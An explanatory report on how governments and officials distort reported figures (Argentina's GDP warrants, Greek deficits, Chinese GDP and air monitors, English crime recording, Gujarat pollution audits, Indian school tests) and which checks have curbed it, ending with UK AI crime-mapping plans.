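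In August and September 2013 the economy ministry budgeted for a payment, using forecasts in 1993 prices. In March 2014 INDEC rebased GDP to 2004 prices. Growth in 2013 was 2.93% on the new figures, and in December the government announced that it owed nothing. INDEC had already published three quarters of 2013 in the old prices and had the data for the fourth. Popplewell pointed out that the payment would have been due if INDEC had waited a year to switch to 2004 prices.

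The timing looks suspicious, but IMF pressure and an outdated base year could also explain it. The IMF had been demanding a new base year since June 2011 and formally censured Argentina in February 2013. That December, a group of IMF executive directors wanted the rebasing finished by 31 March 2014, and INDEC published the first figures on 27 March. International guidance recommends a new base year every five to ten years, and Argentina had used 1993 for about twenty.

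Four investors sued in London. They argued that the contract entitled them to the money whatever the new series showed and, if that failed, that Argentina had produced the GDP figures in bad faith. Picken accepted the first argument in April 2023. He declined to rule on the second because it was a serious allegation against a sovereign state and he no longer needed to decide it. The courts decided only what one sentence of the contract meant, although Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds press US courts to recognise UK judgement* links the investors' victories to allegations of manipulation.

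The sentence covers what happens after a rebasing. Let *T* be the table's figure for a year, *N* that year's GDP in the new prices and *O* the same year's GDP in 1993 prices. The contract multiplies *T* by *N*/*O*, so the first condition becomes

*N* > *T* × *N*/*O*, which is the same as *O* > *T*.

The new series cancels out, including in the test for growth, so on the investors' reading a payment is due whenever growth in 1993 prices exceeds the growth in the original table. Argentina wanted to calculate the fraction once, for 2012, and apply it to every later year. That would rescale the table but leave the required growth unchanged.

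| Reading of the contract | 2013 growth in 2004 prices | Growth required | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's | 2.93% | 3.22% | No |
| The investors' | 2.93% | About 1.3% | Yes |

The lower hurdle follows from the court's figure for 2013 in the old prices, 491.3 billion pesos, up from 468.3 billion in 2012. Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026) gives both figures, which imply growth of 4.9%. Because the old series grew faster than the new one, the contract lowers the hurdle proportionally, to 1.0322 × 1.0293/1.049, or about 1.013.

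The Court of Appeal upheld the investors' reading in June 2024. The sentence refers to GDP for "such" year, meaning the year whose payment is in question, and never mentions a year of changeover. It also specifies 1993 prices for the life of the securities. After a second rebasing, Argentina's reading would require replacing 1993 with another year.

Argentina objected that no sensible investor would link payments until 2035 to an economy measured by the methods of 1993. Popplewell accepted that Argentina's version might be preferable in some respects, but it was not what the parties had written. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led Argentina's debt restructuring, had also said publicly in 2014 that the securities should pay, which made it hard to call the investors' reading absurd. Argentina's expert warned that this reading could force the country to pay during a recession. In his example, GDP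 fell by 10% in one series and grew by 3.3% in the other, a gap almost four times the largest in any year since 1950.

The risk of manipulation also counted in the investors' favour. English law would stop Argentina from rebasing for an improper purpose, but not from choosing the cheaper of two legitimate dates. Popplewell considered this a real reason for investors to prefer a fixed series. A fixed series prevents the debtor from benefiting from a change of method, but it would not keep false data out of the old calculation.

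### Recalculating 2013

The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal by Argentina in October 2024, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina rejected by UK Supreme Court in US$1.5-billion bond case* (2024). The judgment is final but mostly unpaid. The bondholders' trustee has received about €314 million from a bank guarantee. *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026), by the investors' law firm Quinn Emanuel, puts the amount outstanding, with interest, at about €1.6 billion.

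Because the old series determines what Argentina owes, Picken had ordered it to resume publishing GDP in 1993 prices, using a method as close as possible to that of 2006–2012. INDEC published the first of these figures in July 2024. Its latest figure for 2013 is 429.2 billion pesos, more than 12.5% below the court's. By INDEC's figures, the economy grew fast enough for a payment in 2021 and 2022, but GDP was below the required level in both years. If INDEC's growth rates are applied to the court's 2013 figure instead, GDP exceeds the required level in 2017, 2021 and 2022.

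In March 2026 the investors asked the High Court to declare that Argentina had broken the order. They value the three extra payments at €1.58 billion, including interest. It is less clear that growth was fast enough in 2017, because INDEC's figures fall slightly short of the trigger and the investors rely on a private economist's index instead.

According to Palladian Partners, Argentina answers that the old method exaggerated growth and that the new one is the most accurate available. Argentina may be right, and the IMF had made a similar complaint, but the court ordered it to use the old method, including its faults. The investors also say that the new figure implies an economic contraction of 8.35% in 2013, which nobody noticed at the time. That argument is weaker because it compares INDEC's new figure for 2013 with its old one for 2012. Argentina says it has recalculated the earlier years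 too but has not published the results. If those are also lower, the contraction disappears, but the gap between them and the original figures would show how far the method had changed.

In a separate New York case over the dollar securities, investors claimed at least $5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025). In September 2025 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the hedge funds' own claims but let the trustee continue for the years after 2016. She also dismissed the trustee's allegation of bad faith for failing to state a valid legal claim, according to *S&C Obtains Dismissal of Claims for Argentina in Litigation Over GDP-Linked Securities* (2025), by Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell. No court has therefore ruled on whether Argentina falsified the 2013 figure.

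By late June 2026, Argentina had settled with other old creditors but still faced the London judgment and the new claims, as Maza (2026) reported in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, called the London case a legal problem. The analyst Sebastián Maril replied that a final judgment is simply a debt and said the IMF now treats it as one (*Sebastián Maril*, Noticias y Protagonistas, 2026).

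### Greece's deficit and the statistician who raised it

A government may also want to understate a figure, as Greece did with its deficit. EU countries report their budget deficits twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. A deficit above 3% of GDP can start a procedure that may end in a fine for a country that uses the euro. Finance ministers vote on the main steps, so the penalty is not automatic. In 2003 they suspended the procedure against France and Germany.

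Greece qualified for the euro with a reported deficit of 1.8% of GDP for 1999. A 2004 review raised the figure to 3.4% because Greece had understated its military spending and overstated the surplus in its social security funds. In 2001 Greece had also arranged currency swaps with Goldman Sachs at artificial exchange rates, which reduced its recorded debt by roughly €2.4 billion. The swaps were real contracts but worked like a loan, so they were closer to reclassification than falsification.

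The figures for 2009 then rose four times over, in a little more than a year and a half.

| When Greece reported | Deficit for 2009, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (forecast) | 3.7% |
| October 2009 (forecast by a new government) | 12.5% |
| April 2010 | 13.6% |
| November 2010 | 15.4% |

Part of this increase came from the recession and an election year rather than hidden spending, since the first figure was only a forecast. But the new government also revised the deficit for 2008, a year that was already over, from 5.0% to 7.7%. In January 2010 the European Commission reported severe irregularities in the figures Greece had sent in 2009, including incorrect data. It blamed poor methods and a system that left statisticians exposed to political pressure. Eurostat had publicly expressed reservations about Greek figures five times since 2004 but had not been able to fix the problem.

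Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the IMF, took charge of the Greek statistics office in August 2010. Under him, the office counted more loss-making public companies as part of the government, as EU rules required. This helped raise the reported deficit to 15.4% of GDP. Eurostat accepted the figures without reservations.

Greek prosecutors nevertheless accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit and costing the country €171 billion. The dates count heavily against this, because Greece agreed its first international rescue loan in May 2010, three months before he took the job, and his office added only 1.8 of the 11.7 points by which the figure rose. Political opponents could still argue that the last revision justified harsher cuts, but they would also have to show that the revision was wrong.

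The courts eventually cleared him of falsifying the deficit. But in 2017 an appeal court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without putting them to a vote of the office's board, although Europe's statistical code leaves that decision to the head of the office alone. He also lost a civil case for "simple slander", an offence that can cover true statements, after he criticised the work of a former head of the national accounts.

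In the earlier model of one reporter, scruples and the risk of discovery discouraged exaggeration. Georgiou's case suggests that reporting an honest figure can also harm the reporter. A Greek statistician who finds an error that favours the government now knows that correcting it may lead to similar treatment.

### Growth targets and careers in China

Chinese officials have a more personal reason to adjust GDP. Every level of government has set growth targets, and the Communist Party decides who is promoted. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their province had grown faster. The party doesn't follow a formula, and it also weighs loyalty, connections and many other factors. The growth figure is a target for managers, like the crime count in Washington, except that for many years the provinces calculated their own GDP.

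In 2012 the GDP figures of China's provinces added up to about 11% more than the national total. Some of that excess was innocent, because two provinces can both count the output of a company that operates in both. Wallace, cited in Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), found that provincial officials exaggerated the growth they reported to the national government. Martinez considers this bottom-up reporting unusual outside China.

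Some local governments later admitted that their figures were false.

| Place | What officials said | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Liaoning, January 2017 | Cities and counties had falsified government revenue from 2011 to 2014 | About 20% |
| Inner Mongolia, January 2018 | Industrial output for 2016 was too high | About 40% |
| Binhai, a district of Tianjin, January 2018 | GDP for 2016 was too high | About a third |

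Only the last of these admissions concerned GDP itself, and it was more about which companies Binhai counted than about made-up figures. Binhai had included companies that were registered there but did their business elsewhere. The first two admissions concerned revenue and industrial output. False industrial output feeds directly into GDP, while false revenue is a sign that officials were willing to make up economic figures.

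The people who made the admissions may also have benefited from them. A new governor who writes off a predecessor's false output starts from a lower base, which makes later growth look better. Exaggerated revenue figures can cost a province money, because the central government gives more help to poorer regions. The sizes of the admitted errors are therefore not neutral measurements either.

China's National Bureau of Statistics began calculating provincial GDP itself with the figures for 2019. Revisions after a national economic census had just cut Tianjin's 2018 GDP by about 29% and Jilin's by about 25%. The change took the calculation away from officials whose careers depend on the result, just as central marking in New York took grading away from teachers. But the bureau still needs data from local companies and offices, so the change protects the calculation better than the data behind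 it. The bureau also answers to a government that has its own national growth target.

### Reported growth and light at night

Satellites can provide an independent measure of output, because a government cannot easily make its country look brighter from space. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compares reported GDP with the light that satellites recorded at night. Light is a crude measure of output, but the comparison works if its errors are similar in democracies and autocracies. The data cover 184 countries, with lights from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Martinez measures each country's level of autocracy using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation.

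The method uses this equation, where *A* measures how autocratic a country is in a given year:

ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + *β* ln(lights) + *γA* + *δA* ln(lights).

The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as how many street lamps they use. The year effect removes changes that occur everywhere at once. The term *γA* allows autocracies to have more or less GDP for a given amount of light. The coefficient *δ* shows whether a given increase in light goes with more reported growth in an autocracy than in a democracy. If nobody manipulates GDP and the method is sound, *δ* should be zero, but Martinez finds it is positive.

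His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly GDP growth by about 35%. Suppose light grows by 10% in both a democracy and an autocracy, and that in a democracy this normally goes with 3% GDP growth. An autocracy with the same true growth would report 3 × 1.35, or 4.05%. After ten years, its economy would be 34% larger but would appear 49% larger. Dividing a reported figure by 1.35 corrects it, so reported growth of 6% becomes about 4.4%.

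The same multiplication makes no sense in a recession. A true fall of 2% would become a reported fall of 2.7%, and no government would exaggerate in that direction. The 35% is best read as an average across many countries, most of them with growing economies. It is a poor guide to a single country in a single year.

In an earlier version of the work, Martinez found that the mix of industries did not explain why autocracies report more growth for the same light. This was the most obvious alternative to cheating, because autocracies could show the same pattern if they grew through industries that use little light. Differences in urbanisation, access to electricity and how concentrated the lights were did not explain it either. Nor did income or the quality of a country's statistical system, which might have mattered because a weak statistical office can make honest mistakes.

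The satellite measurements of light could also be misleading. Satellites wear out and their replacements have different sensors, and the sensors cannot register any further increase once a city centre is bright enough. If autocracies built mostly in such places, the satellites would not record that growth. Martinez accounted for changes of satellite, geographic location and this upper limit, and the difference remained.

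The difference was larger when exaggeration should be most tempting, in years of low growth and in the year before an election. It appeared in investment and government spending, for which statisticians depend on the government's own records, but not in private consumption, which household surveys can check, or in exports and imports, which trading partners also record.

These patterns fit manipulation better than an honest measurement problem. The investment pattern could also arise if autocracies really build more dams, railways and weapons, which would raise investment and government spending without adding much light at night. But that would not easily explain why the difference grows before elections, unless governments also time their building around the vote. The difference was absent in countries that had joined an IMF scheme for publishing detailed statistics, but governments with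 the least to hide may be the most likely to join.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The earlier version, which covered 179 countries up to 2008, estimated that the most autocratic governments reported growth 1.15 to 1.3 times the true rate. On that estimate, true growth of 3% would be reported as 3.45% to 3.9%, compared with 4.05% in the published version.

Adjusting the figures changes which countries look successful. In the unadjusted data, only 4 of the 20 fastest-growing countries between 1992 and 2008 were democracies that Freedom House rated "free", compared with 9 after adjustment. China's economy grew to more than 3.3 times its original size by the official figures and a little under 2.5 times by the adjusted ones, which is still very fast. The adjustment applies an average for governments of China's type, so it is not separate evidence about China. Martinez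 lists some studies that found China exaggerated its growth, and others that found no exaggeration or even that the official growth figures were too low.

### Incomes near the limit for aid

A poor country can have a reason to make its economy look smaller. The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to countries whose gross national income per head is below a limit. Gross national income is GDP plus income from abroad, minus income that goes abroad. A country just above that limit would benefit from reporting a lower income, whereas payments for each vaccinated child gave governments a reason to report more vaccinations.

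In 2017 Kerner, Jerven and Beatty tested for bunching just below the limit and found signs of manipulation in countries that depended heavily on foreign aid. This makes sense, because a government that receives little aid has little to lose by crossing the limit.

The rule is less automatic than Argentina's contract. The World Bank also considers whether a country can borrow elsewhere, makes exceptions for some small states, and usually phases out its help over several years. Governments also cannot control their reported income exactly, because the Bank converts it into dollars at an average exchange rate. These factors should weaken bunching, so a failure to find it would not prove that governments were honest.

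A government could stay under the limit without falsifying anything by delaying a rebasing of its GDP. When Ghana updated its base year in 2010, its measured GDP rose by about 60%, and the country moved from the World Bank's low-income group to the lower-middle-income group. Ghana published the figure anyway, perhaps because a government can also gain from looking richer to investors and voters.

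Martinez found a related pattern when comparing reported growth with night lights. Among countries initially poor enough to qualify for IDA aid, autocracies did not report excess growth relative to their lights until their income passed the limit. This suggests that fear of losing aid offset the usual temptation to exaggerate until they crossed the limit, though it does not show that they understated their incomes while eligible. Dividing every autocracy's reported growth by 1.35 would therefore correct the poorest ones for an exaggeration they had probably not made.

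## Checks that have made reported figures more accurate

Night lights can be used to correct a government's growth figures only after they are reported, and only on average. It is better to get accurate figures in the first place, as England and Wales have been trying to do with recorded crime for more than a decade.

### Repeated inspection in England and Wales

In January 2014 the police inspectorate, then called HMIC and now HMICFRS, began to examine how all 43 police forces recorded crime, because it was worried that performance targets had made the records less accurate. These were managers' targets, as in Washington, and no formula acted on them. Inspectors checked more than 8,000 reports from the public and found that police had failed to record 19% of the crimes, equivalent to over 800,000 a year, according to *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*. The Office for Statistics Regulation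 (OSR) removed the official quality mark from the police figures the same year.

The inspectors have since returned to each force every few years. The force hands over three months of records of calls and online reports that seem to involve a crime. Inspectors take a random sample, listen to the original phone calls, decide what the rules required the police to record, and look for the matching crime record. This lets them find crimes that the police never recorded, which a check of the crime records alone would miss.

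HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* gives these estimates of the share of reported crimes that police recorded.

| Inspections | All crime except fraud | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

The last row makes police recording look slightly better than it was. In May 2023 the Home Office changed the rules so that when a victim reports stalking or harassment together with another offence by the same person, the police usually record one crime, which leaves fewer crimes to miss. The safest comparison ends in 2021–22, by which time the share of crimes missing from police records had fallen from 19.5% to about 7%.

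Police still fail to record many crimes. They recorded 5,309,536 in the year to March 2025, and inspectors estimate that 2.3% of those should not have been recorded. Removing them leaves about 5.19 million. If that is 94.8% of the true total, the total is about 5.47 million, and the police missed roughly 285,000.

Better recording can look like an increase in crime. If actual violence had stayed the same while the recording rate rose from 66.9% to 86.8%, recorded violence would have risen by about 30%. Judging the police by that figure would have penalised them for recording crime more honestly. The Crime Survey for England and Wales provides a check because it asks people about crimes they have experienced, including those they did not report to the police. If recorded violence rises and the survey shows no increase, better recording is a likely reason.

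The survey cannot settle every such question. It covers different crimes and people from the police figures, and in *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, OSR asked the national statistics office to find out why the two diverge. After the survey's response rates fell, the statistics office asked for its quality mark to be suspended in July 2022, and the survey was still without it in May 2024.

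The inspections' share of the improvement is harder to determine. OSR's *What we found* reports that all nine forces the regulator interviewed credited the inspections, and that several had overhauled their procedures after a bad result. But there were no uninspected forces for comparison, and forces were moving away from crime targets over the same period. In terms of the earlier model, forces had less to gain from a false figure while producing one became harder.

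Forces now separate the staff who record crimes from the staff who monitor performance, an arrangement one force called a "sterile corridor". Some also have a central unit that checks and finalises records, similar to the review unit that Washington closed. Cleveland's recording rate rose from 83.4% to 96.4% after an overhaul that included bringing back such a unit. London's Metropolitan Police, however, has had one for years, and the rise in its recording rate from 89.5% to 91.7% was within the margin of error.

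The gains can also fade between inspections. Sussex recorded 94.6% of crimes in 2016 but 85.6% in the 2021–22 round. Devon and Cornwall's rate fell from 93.4% in 2017 to 84.0%, then rose to 90.6% at its next inspection. Full compliance "can be resource intensive", according to the *Response from the Police & Crime Commissioner of Devon and Cornwall* (2025). Several other forces had closed their central units to save money and later reopened them or wished they could.

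The headline rates come from incidents whose first label suggested a crime, so they can miss harassment that a call handler logged as antisocial behaviour. HMICFRS therefore took a separate sample of incidents that police had closed as antisocial behaviour against a particular person, and found that police had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in them. Inspection also led some forces to record too many crimes. A few recorded up to 5% more than they should have, sometimes "just in case", and these were often forces that were trying hard to improve.

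### Auditors whom the polluter does not pay

Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, whereas English forces do not choose or pay their inspectors. From 1996, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure its emissions three times a year and send the results to the state regulator. The regulator's officials decided on penalties case by case. They could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and kept the harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limits.

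A plant that disliked its auditor's readings could hire a different auditor the next year. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

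- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the engineers. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

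The engineers also took readings at some of the other plants, where the old system continued. Auditors there had reported airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. The threshold model predicts this bunching just below the limit, and the engineers' independent readings showed that the reported bunching was false.

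Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Duflo and colleagues' new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the new system changed how the same firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

The plants responded by polluting less. Their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest sites. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, which makes sense if penalties for extreme pollution were the main deterrent. The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings,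 the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy, so that change probably had its own effect. The new fee added 21,000 rupees ($420) per plant each year, and the repeat readings cost extra. Some false reporting continued: auditors under the new system reported 39% of plants as just within the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

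### Air monitors that send readings directly

A government can also collect readings without relying on a person to pass them on. Pollution targets affect the promotion of Chinese city leaders, whose own staff used to collect and submit the data. For years, a city earned credit for each "blue-sky day", when its pollution index was at or below a cut-off. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) found a suspicious jump at the cut-off in the 2001–2010 data for about half of the cities they studied.

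From about 2012, China's central government connected monitoring stations to a network that sends readings to Beijing and the public in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The average after the switch was 99.5, so the old figures had left out about a third of the pollution.

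The stations kept the same PM10 instruments, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so neither new equipment nor dirtier air explains the increase. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues analysed separately, 33 had clearly under-reported. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

Stricter rules on missing data also helped. A daily average used to need only 12 hours of readings and an annual average only 60 days, so a city could leave out its worst hours and days. The minimums rose to 20 hours and 324 days. The network also alerts officials when readings from neighbouring stations conflict.

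The government expected to spend more than 2 billion yuan on the whole system. Most of that was for instruments to measure pollutants the old stations did not cover, so connecting the existing PM10 instruments must have cost much less.

Direct transmission protects a reading only after the sensor has taken it. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings became implausibly low. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Yang, 2026) describes a 2018 case in Linfen in which people blocked air inlets, sprayed water on sensors, pointed electric fans at them and switched equipment off at night. This lowered readings by 30 to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people, and a former director of the environmental bureau went to prison for two years.

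Officials can also switch a monitor off when they expect high pollution. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found that a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert. Requiring a minimum number of readings makes this harder.

It is even harder to prevent officials from focusing real improvements on the places being measured. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that Chinese officials concentrated their efforts around the automated monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2%. People who lived beside a monitor breathed cleaner air, and the readings were accurate, but they became a poorer guide to pollution in the rest of the city.

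### When a city hires its own monitor

In 2016 the Chinese government transferred the operation of these stations from the cities to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. It divided the country into twelve lots and gave each firm two. As in the Gujarat reform, the party being monitored no longer hired or paid the people taking the measurements.

The cities could still give those firms other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform a city was 16.6 percentage points more likely to have awarded a contract to the firm that ran its stations, from a base of 12.5%. Once a city had signed such a contract, the pollution readings from its stations fell but the satellite readings did not. Environmental officials also penalised fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that, in cities with these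 contracts, collusion undid 65 to 130% of the reform's improvement.

Yang offers more innocent explanations. A city may find it convenient to hire a firm that already works there. The satellite data also average pollution over areas about 10 kilometres wide, so they might not show a real improvement if factories moved from beside a station to a few kilometres away.

The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion, which convenience does not explain. The objection about satellites is stronger, and Fisman and colleagues would need finer images to answer it. Yang also points out that a city could once tamper without offering anything in return, but now has to find a contract to offer. By that argument, the reform made manipulation harder even in the cities that evaded it.

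Paying auditors centrally is not enough to prevent leniency if they can earn other money from the same client. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings had a different kind of licence and could never become those plants' auditors. They therefore could not be rewarded for leniency with future auditing work, though a determined plant owner might have found another way to reward them.

### Tablets instead of answer sheets

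Indian schools offer a test of automatic recording in a low-stakes setting. Madhya Pradesh tests about 7 million pupils a year, but the results do not affect whether pupils move up a year or what their teachers earn. Singh (2020), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, had outsiders repeat the test with the same questions in 283 schools a month later. Pupils answered 64% of the mathematics questions correctly in the official test and 25% in the retest. Their Hindi score fell from 72% to 38%.

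Chicago's retests also exposed false scores, but teachers there had more to lose than those in Madhya Pradesh, where pupils copied and teachers helped them without any obvious reward. In some middle-school classes in Madhya Pradesh, pupils received different versions of the test and outsiders marked it. Scores in those classes were inflated half as much in mathematics and a quarter as much in Hindi as in other classes at the same schools.

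Singh then ran a randomised trial in more than 2,400 schools in another state, Andhra Pradesh. School staff gave a paper test in 768 of them. In the other 1,694, pupils took the same test on tablets brought by an official from outside the school.

| | Paper test | Tablet test |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with suspicious answers | 38–43% | 2–5% |
| Score compared with an independent paper retest | 16–20 percentage points higher | About the same or slightly lower |

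A class counted as suspicious if its pupils gave very similar answers, scored highly with little variation and left few blanks. Independent staff retested pupils in 117 schools. Tablet scores were slightly lower, probably because pupils were not used to the device.

The paper tests already had several versions and central marking, so the tablets improved on a fairly careful system. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the tablet from that of the visiting official, whose time adds to the cost. It also does not show what would happen if a school's budget depended on the scores. A teacher can still read out the answers for pupils to enter, and more teachers might do so if the stakes were higher.

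The false scores in Madhya Pradesh could still help to identify the weakest schools, because schools stayed in much the same order from year to year. Singh warns that this may be true only because officials had acted on absolute scores and never on rankings. If officials started using the rankings, schools would have a reason to distort those too.

### Drives for better data alongside a ranking

Governments often try cheaper measures, such as training staff and telling them to keep more careful records. In the mid-2010s one Indian state did this while also ranking its districts every month on their health programmes. *Understanding Reasons for and Strategic Responses to Administrative Health Data Misreporting* draws on interviews with 83 officials and observation of 14 district meetings. District staff said that people sometimes compromised the data to reach the top of the ranking. Many justified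 this as a way to protect their jobs, because superiors demanded results that the districts lacked the means to deliver.

The study did not measure how many figures were false or whether the drive made any difference, but it describes why such a drive would struggle. Officials regarded manipulation as socially acceptable, so appeals to honesty had little force, and they doubted that their superiors could hold anyone to account for bad data. IDinsight's *Empowering districts to improve administrative data quality in India* cites a 2016 paper that found a similar pattern in services for mothers and children. Staff over-reported most where their superiors wanted high coverage but had not achieved it.

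As one remedy, the study suggests giving data quality as much weight in the ranking as performance. That could work if outsiders measured the quality, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If districts scored their own records for completeness and consistency, they could inflate those scores too.

### Designing a rule that is harder to exploit

Besides checking reports, a rule-maker can reduce the reward for false ones. The simplest way is to base decisions only on figures the reporter cannot change. For example, the Home Office's main funding formula for police forces in England and Wales estimates a force's workload from the population and social conditions of its area, so a force cannot raise its grant by recording more burglaries.

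A formula based on outside figures leaves out what only the reporter knows. Ofqual's model similarly discounted teachers' grades, and it did not account for schools that had really improved. Outside figures also go out of date, which is partly why Spain stopped using the census for its grants.

A rule-maker can also replace a threshold with a sliding scale. In the earlier example, a reported figure of 59 wins a prize of 100, and moving a figure by *m* costs *m*². If the rule-maker instead pays 5 for each point above 49, up to 100 at 69, one more false point gains 5 and adds 2*m* to the cost, so most reporters stop at *m* = 2.5. True values in the table are assumed to be evenly spread, with one reporter per point.

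| | Prize of 100 at 59 | 5 per point from 49 to 69 |
|---|---|---|
| True values of those who exaggerate | 49 to 59 | 47.75 to 69 |
| Most that anyone adds | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| Total false points | 50 | 50 |
| Money paid in error | 1,000 | About 246 |

The scale cuts the money paid in error by three-quarters, because a false point now earns a small gain instead of the whole prize. The total amount of exaggeration stays at the prize divided by *k* (100/2), however gentle the slope, but is spread over twice as many reporters. The scale also removes most of the bunching, so an investigator loses the easiest sign of manipulation.

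None of the places described so far replaced a threshold with a scale, so only the model supports this argument. A scale would probably not have been enough in China. Ghanem and Zhang found manipulation around the blue-sky cut-off, but Greenstone and colleagues found that cities' average readings were also false, by more than 75 micrograms in a dozen cities.

Colombia's poverty score offers limited support for keeping a formula secret. Scores began to bunch at the cutoff of 47 only after officials received the formula, but officials who did not know the cutoff could still have made families look poorer without causing any bunching. Colombia's later, secret formula did not stop manipulation either.

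Keeping the formula secret also harms honest people. A family that just misses out on health insurance cannot tell whether a wrong entry about its floor or water supply was the reason. Officials who find out the formula can use that knowledge for their own gain. England's 2020 exam model was published too late for schools to point out its faults before it affected pupils.

Changing the formula regularly avoids some of these problems, but it makes one year's figures hard to compare with the next year's, as the 2023 change to the crime-recording rules did. It is better to keep secret which cases an inspector will check. Auditors in Gujarat knew the rules and knew that engineers would repeat one reading in five, but not which readings they would choose. This deterrent works even when everybody understands the formula, and it does not make it harder for a family to challenge a decision.

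### Which checks have the best evidence

The table starts with the check that has the strongest evidence. It ranks the evidence, not the size of the effect.

| Check | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors with repeat readings | Randomised trial with real penalties at stake | Four changes made together |
| Tablet tests brought by an outsider | Larger randomised trial | Low stakes |
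| Direct transmission from sensors | Sudden jump in 123 cities, absent from satellite data | Tampering at the sensor |
| Repeated inspection | Rising accuracy over a decade | No uninspected group |
| Inputs the reporter cannot change | Mostly reasoning | Loss of local knowledge |
| Sliding scales | A model | No trial |
| Secret formulas | One country, before and after | Cannot detect general exaggeration |
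| Drives for better data | Interviews | No measured benefit |

The Gujarat trial ranks above the tablet trial, even though the tablets removed more of the false reporting, because a Gujarati plant could lose its electricity over a bad reading, while a bad score had few consequences for an Indian primary school. Inspection might rank higher if checks were judged by how long they have lasted. The Gujarat trial ran for two years, which was too short for plants to find many new ways of rewarding an auditor. Chinese cities got round each reform of their air monitors within a few years. The English inspections have continued for over a decade, and the national recording rate has risen in every round, although some forces recorded less accurately when the inspectors were away.

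## AI systems that advise on reported figures

In August 2025 the British government launched a competition to build a map that predicts where crime will concentrate in England and Wales. It put in an initial £4 million and wants the map working by 2030. According to a government press release, the map will combine data that police, councils and social services share, including criminal records, the locations of earlier incidents and the behaviour of known offenders. It will rely partly on police records, which inspectors have been re-checking since 2014. Police and their partners would use the map to decide where to send people and money. It would be an AI advisory system because an official would still have to order each patrol.

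Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) describes the second phase of a competition run by UKRI, a research funding agency. This phase began in April 2026. A map will show knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and antisocial behaviour street by street. According to UKRI's page *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, some of the data have never appeared together on a large-scale map before. Local pilots will try to cut the crime they target by 30%, starting with knife crime.

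These two uses give a police force opposite reasons to misreport, since recording more crime in an area brings it more resources but makes the 30% target harder to meet. These incentives need not cancel out, because they apply at different times. If knife crime actually falls by 10%, but a force records 10% too many offences before the pilot and leaves out 15% afterwards, the recorded fall is just over 30%. The organisers could avoid this by judging the pilots on hospital admissions for stab wounds. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, already cites hospital admissions as evidence that knife crime is falling.

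Other software will help produce the records themselves. In September 2026, Cambridgeshire police began a pilot in which residents report some non-emergency crimes in conversation with an AI system (Elworthy, 2026, *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*). A national hub called PoliceAI is meant partly to automate administrative work and could free 3,000 officers for front-line duties, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026).

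### How a false figure passes through a model

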